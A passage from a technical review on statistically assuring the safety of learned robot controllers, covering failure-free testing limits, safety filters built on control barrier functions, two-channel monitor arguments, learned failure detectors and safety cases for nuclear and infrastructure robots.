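Extending the bound from one movement to a whole task requires further assumptions. If 0.5% of steps fall outside the bound, independently of each other, a run of 200 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one such step. To keep that chance below one in a million over 100 steps, the team would need a bound that fails only once in 100 million steps, which would require about 300 million samples.

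The samples must also come from the conditions the controller will create. Akella and colleagues drove their robots to random positions and gave them random commands, but a finished controller may spend its time in a few states that such commands rarely reach. The disturbances in their simulation were random at each step, so they partly cancelled out. A real error, such as a wheel that pulls to the left, can push the robot the same way at every step.

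A single bound for all states is also needlessly loose if the model is accurate in most of them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the bound depend on the state and the command. It compares the two models on a dense grid of states and assumes that the gap changes smoothly between grid points. This assumption can replace samples, but it is doubtful for the probe, because the force changes abruptly when the probe touches the skin. A grid also becomes impractical for a robot with many joints, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 8 for three state variables and by 16,384 for the 14 state variables of a seven-joint arm.

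The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot, using a detailed simulator in place of the real world. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The bound was very loose. It allowed a position error of about 11 centimetres in each 0.01-second step, although the robot could move at most 1 centimetre in that time.

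The formal guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability, covers only the average path. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this and leave individual paths to future work. This is a serious limitation for a safety claim, because the average path can pass safely between two obstacles while some individual runs hit one or the other. In the probe example, the average peak force is 5 newtons, far below the limit, whatever the shape of the tail.

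### Video models as simulators

Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the physics simulator with a video world model, a neural network that takes a camera image and the robot's next actions and generates video of what would happen. The controller reacts to the generated video, the network generates the next part, and a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. With this approach, researchers don't have to build a 3D model of each object or work out equations for soft materials.

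In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its video generator Veo to simulate a two-armed robot. The team compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers on five tasks. On familiar scenes, Veo ranked the controllers accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited images to add hazards to the simulated scene, and found unsafe behaviour that it then reproduced on the real robot.

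Later work reports high correlations between predicted and real success rates. *ProWorld* (2026), a model that also predicts the robot's joint readings, reached 0.95 across three controllers and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

A high correlation between predicted and real success rates is useful for choosing between controllers, but it doesn't make the predicted rates correct. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. If a model underestimated every controller's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1.

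*GigaWorld-1* (2026) judges an evaluator by how well it agrees with real outcomes, including risks, rather than by how realistic its videos look. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding property of a single video "outcome preservation", meaning the video ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have. A video that shows success where the robot would have failed makes the controller look better than it is.

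*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this error for an earlier model, Ctrl-World, using a physics simulator as the reference. Over 240 episodes, Ctrl-World produced 26 false successes, about a quarter of the successes it predicted. It overestimated the success rate by 5.4 percentage points, whereas Veo had underestimated it. A correction measured for one video model therefore can't simply be applied to another.

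Some of these errors have no counterpart in a physics simulator. According to *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a video model may generate a missing object because the instruction mentions it, or show physically impossible contact. *ProWorld* stresses that a model must reproduce the outcomes of failed actions to avoid overrating the controller. This is difficult for rare failures, since the training videos may contain none.

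*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures described in words, to find dangers that ordinary generation may miss. Like other failure searches, it can give engineers useful cases to test but not a failure rate.

Video has a more basic limitation for the probe, because a press at 8.5 newtons and an overload at 9 look almost the same on camera. The model would also have to predict the force. The team could then use the model as the simulator in SureSim, as Badithela and colleagues suggest for future work, but the limit of 3/n would still apply.

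## Safety limits enforced while the robot runs

A team can also try to stop failures as they develop by placing a safety filter between the learned controller and the motors. The filter changes any action that would break a stated limit, and it works the same way whether the action comes from a neural network, a hand-written rule or a human operator. The failure probability then depends less on the controller and more on how often the filter's assumptions are false.

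### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive when state x is safely inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, which says that a system stays safe if h never falls when it is at zero. Some later methods forbade h to fall anywhere, which is stricter than necessary. The modern condition lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

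dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the limit quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem for the action u:

minimize ‖u − learned action‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The filter passes the learned action unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. For many robots the condition is linear in u, so finding that action is a quadratic program that a computer can solve many times a second. Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts within the limit stays there if an action that meets the condition exists in every state. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot past the limit, h becomes negative and the condition forces h to rise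 again.

### A force limit for the probe

For the probe, h can be the force still available before an overload, 8.8 − F newtons. *Guarding Force* (2024) uses the same form for a robot arm in contact with a surface. Suppose that the action is the speed v at which the probe moves into the tissue, and that the tissue has a stiffness of k newtons per millimetre. The force then rises at a rate of kv, and the condition becomes

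v ≤ (α/k)(8.8 − F).

If the engineer sets α/k to 5 millimetres per second for each newton, and the learned controller always commands 10 millimetres per second, the filter does this:

| Measured force | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 19 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 7 N | 9 mm/s | 9 mm/s |
| 8 N | 4 mm/s | 4 mm/s |
| 8.8 N | 0 | 0 |
| 9 N | −1 mm/s | −1 mm/s (withdraws) |

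The engineer doesn't have to know the stiffness k. Stiffer tissue only makes α larger, and the proof works for any positive α. *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) proves this for any contact that behaves like a spring. Dawson, Garrett and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm with a limit of 25 newtons. The arm held a 20-newton weight still, and lowered the load when they added another 5 newtons. The force didn't drop straight away because the load didn't behave like a spring, since a hanging weight pulls about as hard wherever the arm moves it.

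A patient who moves towards the probe also breaks the assumption. If the skin approaches at 2 millimetres per second, the force settles 2/5 = 0.4 newtons above the limit, where the filter withdraws the probe at the same speed. The team can allow for breathing by setting the filter's limit at 8.4 newtons, but that doesn't help with a patient who suddenly sits up.

The unknown stiffness, k, affects safety again when the filter runs in discrete steps. Dawson and colleagues ran theirs 30 times a second, and between updates the probe keeps moving at the last speed set. At a contact force of 5 newtons, the filter allows 19 millimetres per second, or 0.63 millimetres per cycle. On tissue with a stiffness of 1.6 newtons per millimetre, that movement adds about 1 newton to the force. On a rib with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, it adds 6.3 newtons, which exceeds the safe force in a single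 cycle. This filter is safe only up to a stiffness of 6 newtons per millimetre, so the engineer still needs an upper limit on k.

A safety filter can also limit the arm's kinetic energy. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation to pick small objects from a person's palm. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Rewarding low force reduced this to 13%, and adding terms for smooth, careful approaches reduced it to 0.2%, though the paper also reports one violation in 1,000 runs (0.1%). On the real robot, they added a filter that slows the arm whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force stayed below 10 newtons.

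Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy limit also keeps the force below 50 newtons, but this depends on how stiff the hand is. If a spring of stiffness k absorbs an energy E, the peak force is √(2Ek). With 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness is below 4.2 newtons per millimetre. A hand resting on a table could be stiffer than that. The 360 clean handovers support an upper bound of about 0.8% if they count as independent trials, and twelve people is a small sample for judging how much hands differ.

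A filter can limit depth instead of force. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) converts a force limit into a depth limit, using a law that relates force to deformation. With the incorrect spring law from the soft-tissue example, the depth limit would be 8.8 millimetres, where the true force is 10.8 newtons, so the filter could enforce that limit on every press and still allow overloads.

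### When no safe action exists

The optimisation problem can have no solution when the safety limit conflicts with what the motors can do (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*). *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) names motor limits as one of the two main difficulties, along with finding a valid h. In *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) let the program exceed the torque limits at a penalty, so that it always returns an answer, and a feasible one if any exists. If none exists, the motor can't deliver the torque that the program returns.

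Reachability analysis looks for these situations in advance by calculating the states from which the robot can't avoid a failure. For example, a probe that can brake at 1,000 millimetres per second squared needs v²/2,000 millimetres to stop from a speed of v millimetres per second. If the overload depth is 7.6 millimetres, a probe moving at 50 millimetres per second has to start braking by a depth of 6.35 millimetres. A delay of one thirtieth of a second reduces this to 4.7 millimetres. At 100 millimetres per second with the same delay, the probe has to start braking 0.7 millimetres before it touches the skin, so a filter that reacts only to contact force would be too late.

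This calculation can be written on one line for a probe with two state variables. A grid of states is again impractical for a seven-joint arm, so engineers have to approximate the set.

With a backup controller, the team doesn't have to calculate the whole set. Before the robot carries out a learned action, a program predicts the path it would follow if it took that action for one cycle and then switched to a simple backup, such as braking and withdrawing. If the predicted path stays within the limits for every model error the team allows for, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it switches immediately to the backup, which the previous cycle's check has already cleared. The team has to trust the backup and the predictions, but can treat the neural network as a black box.

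A backup action only works as a safety limit if it leaves the robot in a safe state. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions that engineers have put on an F-16 jet, which can't rely on stopping because an aircraft can't stop in the air. A robot can usually withdraw a probe without harm, but withdrawing a needle halfway through a biopsy may injure the patient.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built a filter that limits how a humanoid robot can move. An operator wearing a headset steered the robot towards one of two neighbouring electrical switches, and the filter kept its tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the arm holds its position. If the operator keeps pushing towards the forbidden switch, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits for a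 new authorization. That return runs outside the filter, so it needs separate evidence that it is safe. The robot operated the chosen switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one, but 12 rounds are so few that the true rate of wrong-switch errors could still be as high as 22% (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

A filter can also prevent an overload but leave the task unfinished. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that adding a filter can create new resting points where the robot gets stuck. The controller in the table above always commands 10 millimetres per second, so the force would rise slowly towards 8.8 newtons and stay there until someone ended the press.

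### Learning within limits

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied similar limits to the learning process. Their method starts with a Gaussian process model with error bounds and a controller that is safe in a small region. The robot explores only states from which it can still return, according to those bounds. Each measurement tightens the bounds, and the safe region grows. In simulation, the method improved a neural-network controller for a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

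More recently, Lawan and colleagues combined a filter with a model that adapts during use, on a simulated seven-joint arm with large errors in its physical parameters. Mulkana and colleagues used a simpler method to bring a learned controller to hardware. They finished training it in simulation and then added the filter. As a result, their volunteers were never exposed to the early versions that broke the force limit in half of all runs, but the real robot also collected no data to tighten any bounds.

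### Where probability returns

The proofs say that the robot will never cross the limit if certain assumptions hold. Real robots sometimes break those assumptions, so

failure probability ≤ P(model error exceeds its bound) + P(sensing fault) + P(no safe action exists).

The three events can overlap, but adding their probabilities still gives a valid upper bound. A filter that reads the force sensor, which freezes once in 100,000 presses, would not prevent the ten overloads per million presses that this fault causes. Liu and colleagues' filter locates the switches only once, from the robot's head camera, before the arm starts moving. If the robot later shifts relative to the switches, the 5-centimetre margin will be in the wrong place.

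The first probability has to cover the whole press. A rate per control cycle would have to be far lower, as with the step-by-step bounds on the simulation gap.

Known physics helps by making the errors smaller. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how the guarantee holds up when the model is slightly wrong. In practice the engineer keeps a margin. Suppose that the margin is 0.4 newtons and that a physics-structured model halves the standard deviation of the error in predicted force from 0.1 to 0.05 newtons:

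| Distribution of errors | Margin exceeded, before | Margin exceeded, after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 in a million | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1,800 in a million | 73 in a million |

Halving the error lowers the risk in both rows, but the figure in the first row is only as credible as the assumption of a normal distribution. The team could instead keep the risk the same and reduce the margin, which lets the robot operate closer to the limit.

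### Calibrating the error bound

Conformal prediction sets an error bound from data without assuming any particular distribution. The team makes N calibration runs, records the largest model error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate ε, the bound is the error at position

(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The method assumes that the next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. The next run's error is then equally likely to have any of the N + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most ε.

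Even if the team uses the largest error from N calibration runs as the bound, the error on a new run has up to a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration runs. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of recorded errors, and the only valid bound is infinity. The 600 paired presses in the previous section could support a miss rate of about 0.17% at best.

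This is fewer than the 3.0 million clean presses needed for a claim at 95% confidence because the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the miss rate may be well above one in a million. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds also limit the chance of drawing such a set. If the team uses the largest error as the bound, it needs the same 3.0 million runs for 95% confidence.

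Scenario optimisation extends this to designs with several adjustable parameters. The engineer chooses the best design that satisfies the limits in all N sampled scenarios. If the problem is convex, the number of scenarios needed for a violation rate of one in a million at 95% confidence depends only on the number of parameters. One parameter requires 3.0 million scenarios, two require 4.7 million and ten require about 15.7 million.

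The runs also have to resemble later use. A filter changes which states the robot visits, so errors recorded without it may not be exchangeable with errors recorded with it. All these methods have the same limit as failure-free testing, and to get below it the team needs an argument that doesn't rely on counting runs.

### Two channels, one of them simple

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) offer such an argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. It grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

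Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
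3. B is either perfect or imperfect on all demands alike, so its imperfection gives no information about whether A fails on this one. The two probabilities can be multiplied: system failure probability ≤ p_A × p_B.

If a learned controller overloads once in 1,000 presses without a monitor, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance of an overload on any monitored press is at most one in a million.

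The third step assumes that, given the true values of p_A and p_B, whether A fails on a particular demand is independent of whether B is imperfect. It doesn't assume that the two channels' failures are independent, which was false for the two controllers that both failed on hard presses. A hard press can't change whether B is perfect, because perfection is a property of B's design.

This approach requires far fewer tests. A follow-up by Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Rushby summarize it. An assessor with 97.5% confidence in each of the two figures can have 95% confidence in their product, one in a million. Reaching 97.5% confidence in the controller's figure takes about 3,700 presses without an overload, which one robot makes in about a month. Confidence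 in the monitor's figure has to come from analysing the monitor.

### What the argument leaves open

An assessor doesn't know the true values of p_A and p_B, and beliefs about them may be linked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, accept multiplying the two values when they are known, but say that this problem remains. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the team has misunderstood how tissue behaves, and that if so, the controller overloads on one press in ten and the monitor misses these overloads for the same reason. This possibility hardly changes either figure on its own, but it adds ten overloads per million presses to the total.

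Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C for causes common to both channels:

failure probability ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

British nuclear guidance recommended against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such causes. With that value for C, and 1 in 1,000 for each channel, the bound is 11 in a million, of which 10 come from C. Their example allows a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, which gives about 20 in a million. They acknowledge that C may set the overall limit on what anyone can claim.

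They argue that careful design can make shared causes of failure much rarer when a monitor watches a controller during operation, as in the probe example. If the monitor and the controller both read the force sensor that freezes once in 100,000 presses, the bound is again 11 in a million, so the obvious step is to give the monitor its own sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has much experience estimating p_B. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software with formal proofs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the record of earlier, similar systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts from ignorance would need 998 earlier monitors, all perfect, to put the chance that the next one is imperfect at 1 in 1,000. Most of the support for p_B would therefore have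 to come from proof and inspection.

A monitor can also work as specified and still check the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. For the probe, a rule such as "cut the power if the second sensor reads 8 newtons" is simple enough to prove correct, but the proof doesn't show that 8 newtons leaves enough room for the arm to stop. That depends on the tissue and the arm's momentum.

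Most of the filters described above would struggle to qualify as channel B. A formula with one force and one speed might qualify, but a filter that fits boxes to camera images and solves a quadratic program has many more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

### Learned failure detectors

Some monitors are themselves neural networks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm when two signals are high together. One is how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other is how much the controller's proposed actions vary when it generates several for the same situation. FIPER needs no examples of failures, only successful runs to set its thresholds. The tests used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones.

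Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe a failure detector called MIND. It breaks the controller network's internal activity into features that each follow one concept, such as "gripper near the bowl", and learns from successful and failed runs how these features behave before and during a failure. They tested MIND on controllers including π₀.₅, a successor to π₀.

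| Detector and test | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five tasks, best overall threshold | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, five tasks, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% |
| MIND, π₀.₅ in simulation | 99% | 3% |
| MIND, π₀.₅ on a real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% |

FIPER's guarantee comes from conformal prediction and limits only false alarms. Römer and colleagues explain that a guarantee about missed failures would require data on failures. The threshold that produced the 91% has no guarantee for either false alarms or missed failures. With ten calibration runs, conformal prediction couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

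MIND's results on the real robot were uneven. In a second task, stacking cups, it detected every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The stove figures come from the best variant of the detector, and because they are based on only 11 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 56%. In simulation, half of its alarms on π₀.₅ came at least 10 steps after the failure began. That may be early enough to recover a dropped bowl but too late to stop an overload, which lasts only a moment.

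Neither detector can serve as the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. Both have already missed failures, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just the controller's own failure probability.

A team could instead multiply the controller's failure probability by the detector's miss rate. This requires no independence assumption if the miss rate was measured on the kinds of failure that occur in use. For a controller that fails once in 1,000 presses, FIPER's 9% miss rate would give 90 undetected failures per million presses, and MIND's 1% would give 10. But the tests provoked many of these failures by changing the objects or moving them, and nobody knows whether the detectors would do as well on the failures that remain in a clinic. Reaching one in a million would require a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. To show that at 95% confidence, the team would have to record about 3,000 failures and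 detect every one in time.

False alarms would become a problem much sooner. At 50,000 presses a year, a 3% false alarm rate means about 1,500 unnecessary interruptions, and a 35% rate means 17,500. Staff who see that many may start overriding the alarms.

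## Safety cases for robots in infrastructure

With a simple monitor beside the learned controller, the bound on the probe's overload probability was 11 in a million. That figure relies on a test record for the controller, an analysis of the monitor and a judgement about causes that could make both fail. British nuclear regulation requires a safety case, a written argument that sets out such pieces together so that a regulator can check each one and see what depends on it.

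### From a top claim to the evidence

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues use it for robots with learned parts in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Their initial claim, that the robot is acceptably safe, is too vague to check, so they replace it with the claim that the robot meets a list of safety requirements. This replacement needs a side-claim that a robot meeting the whole list is safe enough. They then split claims into parts, make terms precise or calculate one figure from others, until each remaining claim rests directly on evidence.

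A defeater is a reason why one of these steps could fail. Suppose the probe measures the wall thickness of pipes in a nuclear plant, and the operator claims that it overloads a pipe in at most 20 of every million presses. The case might rest on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tests used the same mix of pipes as the plant | Plant records | Old pipes carry scale that the records don't mention |
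| The controller alone overloads at most once in 1,000 presses | 3,700 presses without an overload | All the presses were on a few spare pipes |
| The monitor has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a design fault | Formal proof and inspection | The force limit leaves the arm too little room to stop |
| Shared causes add at most 10 overloads per million presses | Separate sensors and power supplies | Both sensors sit on one bracket, which can bend |

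The last three rows give the bound of 11 in a million, which is below 20. The calculation doesn't use the first row, but if that row is false, the 3,700 presses provide little evidence about the plant.

In the worst case, the doubts about the sub-claims in the table add up, as they did for the two channels. An assessor with 2.5% doubt about each of the four sub-claims could have up to 10% doubt about the top claim. With 40 sub-claims, the sum would reach 100%. Splitting a claim into smaller parts makes it easier to check, but the assessor then needs more confidence in each part to be equally confident in the whole.

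The team has to answer each defeater, for instance by testing the probe on scale-covered pipes cut out of the plant. If it can't, it can restrict the claim to clean pipes or leave the doubt in the case for the regulator to weigh. The team has to treat the assumptions that DNV lists behind statistical bounds the same way, such as the assumption that the simulator resembles the real robot well enough.

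### What the templates leave open

Teams rarely have to invent the structure of a safety case themselves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues at the safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It contains ready-made arguments. Dong and colleagues reuse one of them, which argues that the safety requirements are well defined, cover every source of risk and meet accepted principles for tolerable risk.

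AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving the component's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has an argument template for the team to fill in. At the data stage, for example, the team argues that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

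Neither method gives a formula for how much a better dataset lowers the failure probability or specifies how low that probability must be. One team could complete the verification stage with 60 successful trials and another with 3.0 million, and their arguments would have the same structure. Dong and colleagues designed their framework to complement the Adelard templates on these quantitative questions.

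### Failure rates for safety functions

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, with numerical failure limits, for safety functions such as a cut-off that stops the arm when the force gets too high. If the function works continuously or has to act more than once a year, its level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. If it acts less often, its level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. The table gives the highest rate for each level and the failure-free testing that would support it at 95% confidence.

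| Level | Failures per hour | Clean hours | Robot-years | Failures per demand | Clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 340 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

One robot would therefore have to work day and night for about 340 years to support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A cut-off that rarely has to act is much easier to test, because engineers can trigger it on purpose. Testing a cut-off to level 2 takes 300 trials on a rig, perhaps a few days' work.

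To use the easier columns, the team has to show that the controller rarely triggers the cut-off. At 50,000 presses a year, a limit of one demand a year allows one demand per 50,000 presses. Supporting that claim takes 150,000 presses without a demand, or three years with one robot. A controller that overloads once in 1,000 presses would trigger the cut-off 50 times a year, so the hourly rates would apply.

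To qualify for a level, a system must meet the required failure rate, and its software must be developed using methods the standard prescribes. The standard includes these methods because software fails through design faults rather than wear. They assume that engineers write and review the program, so they fit a trained network poorly. This is another reason to keep the cut-off simple and use learning only in the controller.

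### An underwater vehicle, from images to collisions

Dong and colleagues completed most of a quantified safety argument for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. A neural network recognises six kinds of object in the camera images, but a conventional controller steers the vehicle, so the study assesses learned perception rather than a learned controller.

They first looked for ways the vehicle could cause harm. For each flow of data between its parts, they asked what would happen if the value were late, missing or wrong. If the network mislabels a pipe, for example, the path planner may bring the vehicle too close and cause a collision. A fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of faults lead to an accident, links the mislabelled pipe to the collision. Engineers can then work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a requirement for the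 network.

The study illustrates the tree without putting probabilities on it, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the operator tolerates a collision in one of 10,000 missions and allots half of that to mislabelled objects. The vehicle meets 20 objects per mission, and a separate sonar fails to catch a wrong label one time in 100. The network's misclassification probability p must then satisfy

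20 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.00005,

so p can be at most one in 4,000. About 12,000 independent images without an error would support this at 95% confidence. The factor of 0.01 has to be the sonar's miss rate for objects that the camera gets wrong, which may be higher than usual if silt hides a pipe from both.

To estimate p with fewer labelled images, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and compute

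p = Σ wᵢeᵢ,

where wᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In a test with two-dimensional data, the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the cells were 0.004 wide and there were 62,500 of them.
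2. Estimate each weight wᵢ by fitting a smooth distribution to recorded data.
3. Draw random inputs in each cell and count the errors. Recorded points supply the correct label. If a cell contains none, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. If recorded points in a cell disagree, the whole cell counts as misclassified.
4. Add up the weighted errors and use the variance of the sum to calculate an upper bound.

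Each camera image in this study consists of 196,608 numbers, too many to divide into cells, so a second network compresses it to eight. The program estimates the operating distribution from the compressed images. It then tests small regions around a random sample of images, using splitting to find rare errors.

| Data | Error on ordinary test data | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
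| Two-dimensional, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Two-dimensional, few data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Two-dimensional, many data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 32% |
| Small photographs, network trained on altered images | 16% | 9.7% |

These results call for caution. The method assumes that the recorded data represent actual use. If they do, the ordinary test error should already estimate the same probability, yet for the digits the new estimate is 50 times lower. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to robustness, meaning how well the network handles small disturbances around each input. Ordinary tests leave those disturbances out, which can explain why the estimate for photographs is higher, but it does not readily explain why adding them should make errors rarer. In the two-dimensional tests, one possible cause is the majority vote,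 because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there.

For the main example, Dong and colleagues also report an upper bound that doesn't match their variance. Their formula gives a 97.5% bound of 0.88% for the reported variance of 0.000004, but the published bound is 0.4899%. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues plot the estimated misclassification probability but do not calculate the chance of a collision. Training on images altered to fool the network lowered the estimate, but it also reduced the average precision on ordinary test images from 0.92 to 0.85, and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. On a real wheeled robot that read traffic signs, the same kind of training cut precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can make the network less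 reliable overall.

They find it hard to justify treating the errors in different cells as independent, and they call the majority vote a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some region. They are also unsure where the target at the top of the tree should come from. They suggest matching human divers or the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but nobody has collected enough accident data on either. In the talk *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021), a member of the team, describes such targets as missing and asks whether regulators or standards will eventually supply them.

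Adapting the method to a learned controller would take more than new data. Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which an object appears so that they can treat inputs as independent, whereas a controller's inputs depend on its own earlier actions. The team could treat the starting conditions of each press as one input, but two presses that start almost identically can still end differently if the probe slips in one.

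### What regulators and operators ask for

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals for British nuclear operators and lets them choose how to meet them. It applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. The operator must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing each further reduction against its cost and effort. Established good practice normally helps settle what is reasonable, but World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes British regulators as saying that little exists for AI.

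ONR has since worked with nuclear companies to examine two proposed uses of AI, both of which classify camera images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why either would conflict with existing rules. It also says that nuclear sites have put very little AI into operation, especially for safety-related functions. An operator may therefore need extra protection during commissioning and early use, until it understands the risks better. ONR does not present these findings as a formal regulatory position. Neither use involves a robot that learns how to move.

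Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, rates the risk of an AI system by its autonomy, the consequences of a failure and how easily people or monitors can detect the failure. It leaves out how often failures occur, because this may be hard to determine for AI. Adelard says the ratings aren't absolute levels of risk. They can help a regulator decide how closely to examine a robot, but they can't replace a failure probability. The route map recommends developing and testing assurance methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy.

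Some failures of the pipe probe are harder to detect than others. A force sensor can register an overload at once, but a thickness reading of 9 millimetres looks normal even if the wall is really 6. The wrong reading could do more damage than the overload, because the plant might keep using a pipe that it should replace.

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report the discussion without attributing views to particular bodies. Participants considered four examples:

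| Setting | The robot's task | What the safety case should address |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Look for landslips and overgrown plants beside the track | Straying into operational areas, trespassers, theft, dependable collision sensors |
| Nuclear | Photograph a room containing radioactive material | Hardware protection against software errors, inspections missed through mapping errors |
| Underwater | Photograph and grip the piles of a pier, which divers now inspect | Changing conditions inshore and offshore, reliable sensing without human oversight |
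| Drone | Find fires and spray them | Unsafe decisions as well as technical faults, people nearby, cyberattacks |

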